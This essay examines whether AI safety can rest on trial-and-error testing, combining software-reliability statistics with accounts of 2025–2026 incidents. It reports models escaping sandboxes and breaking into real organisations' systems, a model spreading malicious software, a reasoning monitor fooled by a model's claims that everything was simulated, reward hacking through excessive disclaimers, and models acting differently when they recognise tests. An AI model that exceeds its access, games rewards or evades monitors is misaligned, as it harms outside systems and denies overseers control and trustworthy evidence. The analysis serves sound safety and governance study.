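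The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini studied what this means for software on which lives depend. A common requirement for airliners was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. That isn't excessive. Across 1,000 aircraft and 30 years, it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. But Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that nobody could confirm it by testing. They start from complete ignorance about the failure rate and suppose that a program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. Its chance of surviving another $t$ hours is then

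$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A program that has run without failure for 1,000 hours has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. For an even chance of lasting another billion hours, testers would first need to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Removing software faults as they appear improves reliability less and less. In one military system, the average time between failures was about 290 units of running time when testers had found 40 faults. By the 130th fault, they had done nearly twelve times as much testing, but the average time between failures had risen less than fourfold, to about 1,050 units. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

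Other evidence doesn't provide the required certainty. If a method of writing software has succeeded ten times out of ten, Laplace's rule gives it an 11 in 12 chance next time, which is far too low. Engineers can have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine their outputs by vote, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A mathematical proof covers a description of the program and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even if engineers built such a reliable system, they wouldn't know it until people had used it for a very long time.

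They advised against designs that need such reliability from complex software, but they didn't claim that testing is useless or that every system has the same limit. British guidance for nuclear power stations, for example, told engineers never to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so they also had to provide separate protection.

*"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on* (2011) stands by the earlier paper's basic message, but notes that faster computers have made far more testing possible. Ten thousand copies of a program can run 3 million one-minute trials in five hours. The doubts are then about the tests themselves, including whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the results can be trusted.

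The rule of three works only if the trials resemble real use. Testers who run 3,000 variations on 30 situations learn mostly about those 30. If a failure can occur only under conditions that no test includes, such as access to a real bank account, running more of the same trials won't reveal it.

Learning by trial and error also fails if the system can tell a test from real use. Suppose an AI behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use. Then only the tests it doesn't recognise provide information about how it behaves in real use. The table shows what 3,000 trials without a failure would establish in that case.

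| Share of tests the AI recognises | Informative trials | 95% upper bound on failures in real use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 300 | 1% |
| 99% | 30 | 9.5% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 63% |
| All | 0 | No bound at all |

Harms suggests isolating a few copies of an AI and adjusting their surroundings until they seem to believe nobody is watching. He accepts that some clues would remain but thinks the results would still be evidence. The table partly supports him, since even an AI that recognises nine tests in ten can't hide a failure rate of several per cent for long. Wentworth objects that people who rely on indirect measurements like this are usually not measuring what they think they are. The left-hand column is the weak point here. Running ten times as many tests has the same effect as moving up a row, but testers who don't know which row they are in can't tell how many tests they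 need.

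## How far AI development meets those requirements

AI companies have been learning by trial and error for years and can point to results. OpenAI used to expect a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, and in 2019 it held back GPT-2 because it feared malicious use. According to its 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to release the current one and learn from what goes wrong.

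In April 2025 the method worked about as intended. OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. The company started to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. Its engineers concluded that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings had probably weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check, and they made flattery one of the things to test before a release. (Some testers had warned that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its measurements looked good.)

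Barnett and colleagues argue that corrections of this kind made models much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5. That seems right for the failures that users notice. Flattery was an easy case because hundreds of millions of people were exposed to it and waiting three days for a correction did nobody much harm. OpenAI warns that lessons from earlier models are useful "but not definitive" for later ones.

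### Trying again until the warnings stop

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, also from 2025, applies trial and error to alignment. The title refers to the barriers that keep bowling balls out of the gutter. Developers train a model and examine it in several largely independent ways, for example by looking for warning signs inside the network and by trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they find signs of misalignment, they work out roughly what caused it, go back to an earlier saved copy and change the training. They repeat this until the signs stop appearing, and they keep monitoring the model after release.

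Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview in February 2026. Researchers had noticed that the model was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. They repaired the tasks and resumed training from an earlier copy of the model.

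Anthropic admits that reusing the same tests in this way weakens them, as Wentworth's argument about hidden problems would suggest. Suppose each attempt has a chance $a$ of producing a well-aligned model, and the tests catch a misaligned one with probability $d$ and never reject a good one. The chance that the first model to pass is misaligned is then

$$\frac{(1-a)(1-d)}{a+(1-a)(1-d)}$$

| Chance that one attempt produces a well-aligned model | Chance that the model that passes is misaligned, if tests catch 90% | If tests catch 99% |
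|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 47% | 8% |

The same tests can therefore be excellent or nearly useless depending on how hard alignment is, which nobody knows. The formula also treats every attempt as independent. A company would do better than the formula predicts if each retry improved the training, and worse if the retries gradually selected for problems the tests miss. Anthropic guesses that a developer with excellent versions of all the checks it proposes could repeat the cycle of testing and retraining thousands of times without much damage. With only two or three checks, a handful of rounds might be too many.

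Anthropic wrote the plan for AIs at about the level of human experts. It expects the plan's assumptions to start failing for systems that reason much better than people, partly because such systems might get past the checks in ways no human tester would have thought of.

### Four break-ins during tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model must break into a mock computer system and find hidden information. It found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

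Until then nobody had noticed. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July hadn't detected anything, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August the company found a fourth incident, in records that its search had missed. This one had happened in January, before all the others, in an exercise built by the same outside partner. Had somebody spotted it at the time, Anthropic might have checked the partner's other exercises before three more models got out through them. (A wider search, covering about 481 million records, found nothing else as serious.)

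In July Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational mistakes, because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. In September it revised that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' own account. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. Researchers replayed the episode from various points and altered the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now thinks the incidents involved two kinds of misalignment: explaining away inconvenient evidence and pursuing a narrow task recklessly.

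Anthropic found no single root cause, but it identified one decision that it now calls a mistake and thinks probably made the model worse. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The version without this practice scored slightly worse on alignment, though within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic chose that version because employees found it much more usable.

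Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests, introduced monitoring that can block an action before it happens, and set rules for outside partners. It also built simulations of the conditions behind the incidents, because none of its earlier tests had paired a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. In the search of old records, about one run in 23,500 had gone wrong.

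The two rates measure different things, because in the simulation an automated tester was trying to provoke the model. But together they show that a failure can be very rare across a large collection of tests and common in the one situation that triggers it.

Anthropic ran other models through the same simulations. The table lists some of these models in rough order of release. A sandbox is a sealed computing environment.

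| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the cybersecurity exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox in other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic's newest models are a large improvement on Mythos 5 in both columns, but they did worse than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 in the cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic cautions against relying on the exact order, because the results depend on details of the automated tester. Still, the problem does not appear to shrink steadily with each generation.

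One of Anthropic's existing safeguards, a Claude model that monitors other models, would probably have missed the worst incident. It reads their reasoning and actions after the fact and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did, because Mythos 5 kept writing that everything was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half based on the actions and their results alone.

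The volume of work is also a problem. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing new training tasks faster than it could check them for faults that reward cheating. It froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks it was using. Its automated checks had already flagged some of these, but human reviewers had dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

### OpenAI's pause

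In July, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that employees using a model built for long tasks had run into new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed. It suspended access to the model and used the failures to design new tests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Anthropic replied that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might call for such a pause. On 31 August it disclosed that it had also paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

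According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's August measures required monitoring software to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they had to pause the run at once.

A real alarm followed about a month later, on 20 September. A research model in training, limited to a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the restrictions and contacted a public chatbot while trying to answer a research question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

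In its safety argument for the run, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did, as the company explained in a passage quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it, but this didn't help much because the off switch didn't work.

OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. It abandoned the training run in question and planned a new one with changes to improve alignment. Later that month it stopped giving frontier models internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). In November, it announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a central system could now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and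 that its strongest models were continually testing the containment for gaps.

These changes match what went wrong, and they arrived within two months, much faster than Congress dealt with boilers. The 35 seconds should be read with caution, since it is measured only from the halt order, and in September a person knew about the problem for hours before the run stopped. OpenAI also wants developers to produce a written safety argument before they continue training a frontier model. But OpenAI concedes in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that making such arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is still an aspiration, partly because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

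### When a model suspects a test

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues tested how well models can tell tests from real use. They asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets into the two categories. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, well above chance but below the human score of 0.92.

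The ability matters only if it changes behaviour, and there is evidence that it does. Later in 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI on training its o3 model not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule or doing badly on purpose. Across a wide range of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained model also wrote more often that it was probably being tested. In further experiments, models acted covertly less often when their reasoning treated the situation as a test than when it didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising tests, rather than from a general decline in covert behaviour.

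The 2026 incidents complicate this, because the Claude models behaved worse when they thought they were being tested. In 76% of its severely harmful runs in Anthropic's simulated exercise, Mythos 5 wrote that the whole environment was fake. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people and companies were not. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did severe harm only after writing, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

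Tests of this kind may exaggerate how dangerous a model is in ordinary use. But models do much of their training in simulations, so they may learn to assume that nothing around them is real and keep assuming it in real situations. A test that the model recognises can thus make it look safer or more dangerous than it is, and testers who don't know how the model interprets its surroundings can't tell which.

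### Why the failures did so little damage

None of these failures came close to a catastrophe. A review METR published in October 2026 may help explain why. Anthropic had claimed in a risk report that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training.

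METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

If METR is right, the margin of safety comes mostly from something that AI companies are working to remove. A boiler inspector would not be very reassured to find that a boiler was safe only because its owner hadn't yet turned up the pressure. The review means that the good record so far is poor evidence that the safeguards work, since they have hardly been needed, but it doesn't show that the next model will be dangerous.

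### What outsiders can demand

Outsiders know about most of these incidents because the companies decided to publish them, and they sometimes find out months later. In June, an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on an Australian government website with health statistics, but the authorities didn't hear about it until September, according to TechSpot.

Some American states have passed laws requiring AI developers to report safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

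These deadlines are reasonable, but California's definition of an incident is narrow. It covers death or injury from stolen model weights or from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside tests designed to elicit deception and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the four Claude incidents, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything, so the law probably wouldn't have required a report on any of them.

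Aviation law is much stricter. An American airline must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of any accident, and of certain incidents in which nobody is hurt, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls. It must preserve the wreckage and the recordings. Investigators can enter the site, examine and test equipment, and compel people to hand over records and testify. The manufacturer helps with the technical work, but the board determines the probable cause and publishes its findings.

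Nobody has comparable powers over an AI company, so outside investigators depend on being invited. Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations would examine its alignment and monitoring from inside the company, with procedures for settling disputes and publishing results. These are serious arrangements, and the investigators may learn as much as they would with a subpoena. But a company can decline to renew their access, and a company with more to hide might never offer it.

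The state laws also require large developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks. Illinois will go further and require annual independent audits from 2028. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from other high-risk industries, and notes that new laws increasingly use such frameworks to hold companies to account. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's released models but covers models used internally only in some cases, although several of this year's failures happened during training or testing. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI says it wants governments to act now and strengthen the rules as capabilities grow.

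### A verdict on each requirement

The right-hand column of this table is necessarily more speculative than the middle one.

| Requirement | Present systems | Much stronger systems |
|---|---|---|
| People survive the failure | Met, mostly thanks to the models' limits | Not assured |
| They can see it | Partly met; some failures went unseen for months | Doubtful |
| They can find the cause | Partly met | Unclear; better tools might help |
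| They learn in time | Barely met | Not met at full speed |
| The lesson still holds for the next system | Often, but unevenly | Unknown |
| Somebody acts on it | Mostly met, largely by the companies' choice | Depends on law and competition |

The most worrying point in the table is that the top two rows are likely to get worse together. An AI capable enough to do irreversible harm would probably also be better at recognising tests and at writing reasoning that satisfies a monitor. The harm from pesticides was hard to see but small enough to bear for decades, whereas the equivalent period for AI could be short.

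The causes of AI failures are easier to investigate than those of failures in older technologies, because researchers can replay a failure with one detail changed, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Anthropic still didn't find a root cause, and a model might behave differently if it detected the rerun. Even so, researchers have a better starting point than de Havilland's engineers had with the Comet, and AI tools could improve it further.

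Timing and follow-up depend more on people than on the technology, so they are the easiest to change. Anthropic found the January incident only after at least three more models had made similar mistakes, and a company whose models were improving themselves quickly could be many versions ahead by then. Slowing the pace of development would help, as would a duty to report near misses. In 2026 both companies acted on what they found, voluntarily and at some sacrifice. But the choice of the more usable Mythos 5 shows how easily a company can follow its commercial preference when the safety evidence is ambiguous.

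The remaining requirement is transfer, which is also central to the argument about having only one chance. The evidence from 2026 covers a few generations of models, none of them superintelligent, and even in that range Mythos 5 was worse than the models before it. Anthropic hadn't been tracking biased reasoning before the incidents, so it discovered the improvement in later models retrospectively. Companies could learn more about transfer by recording before they train a model which old fixes they expect to hold, then publishing how many did.
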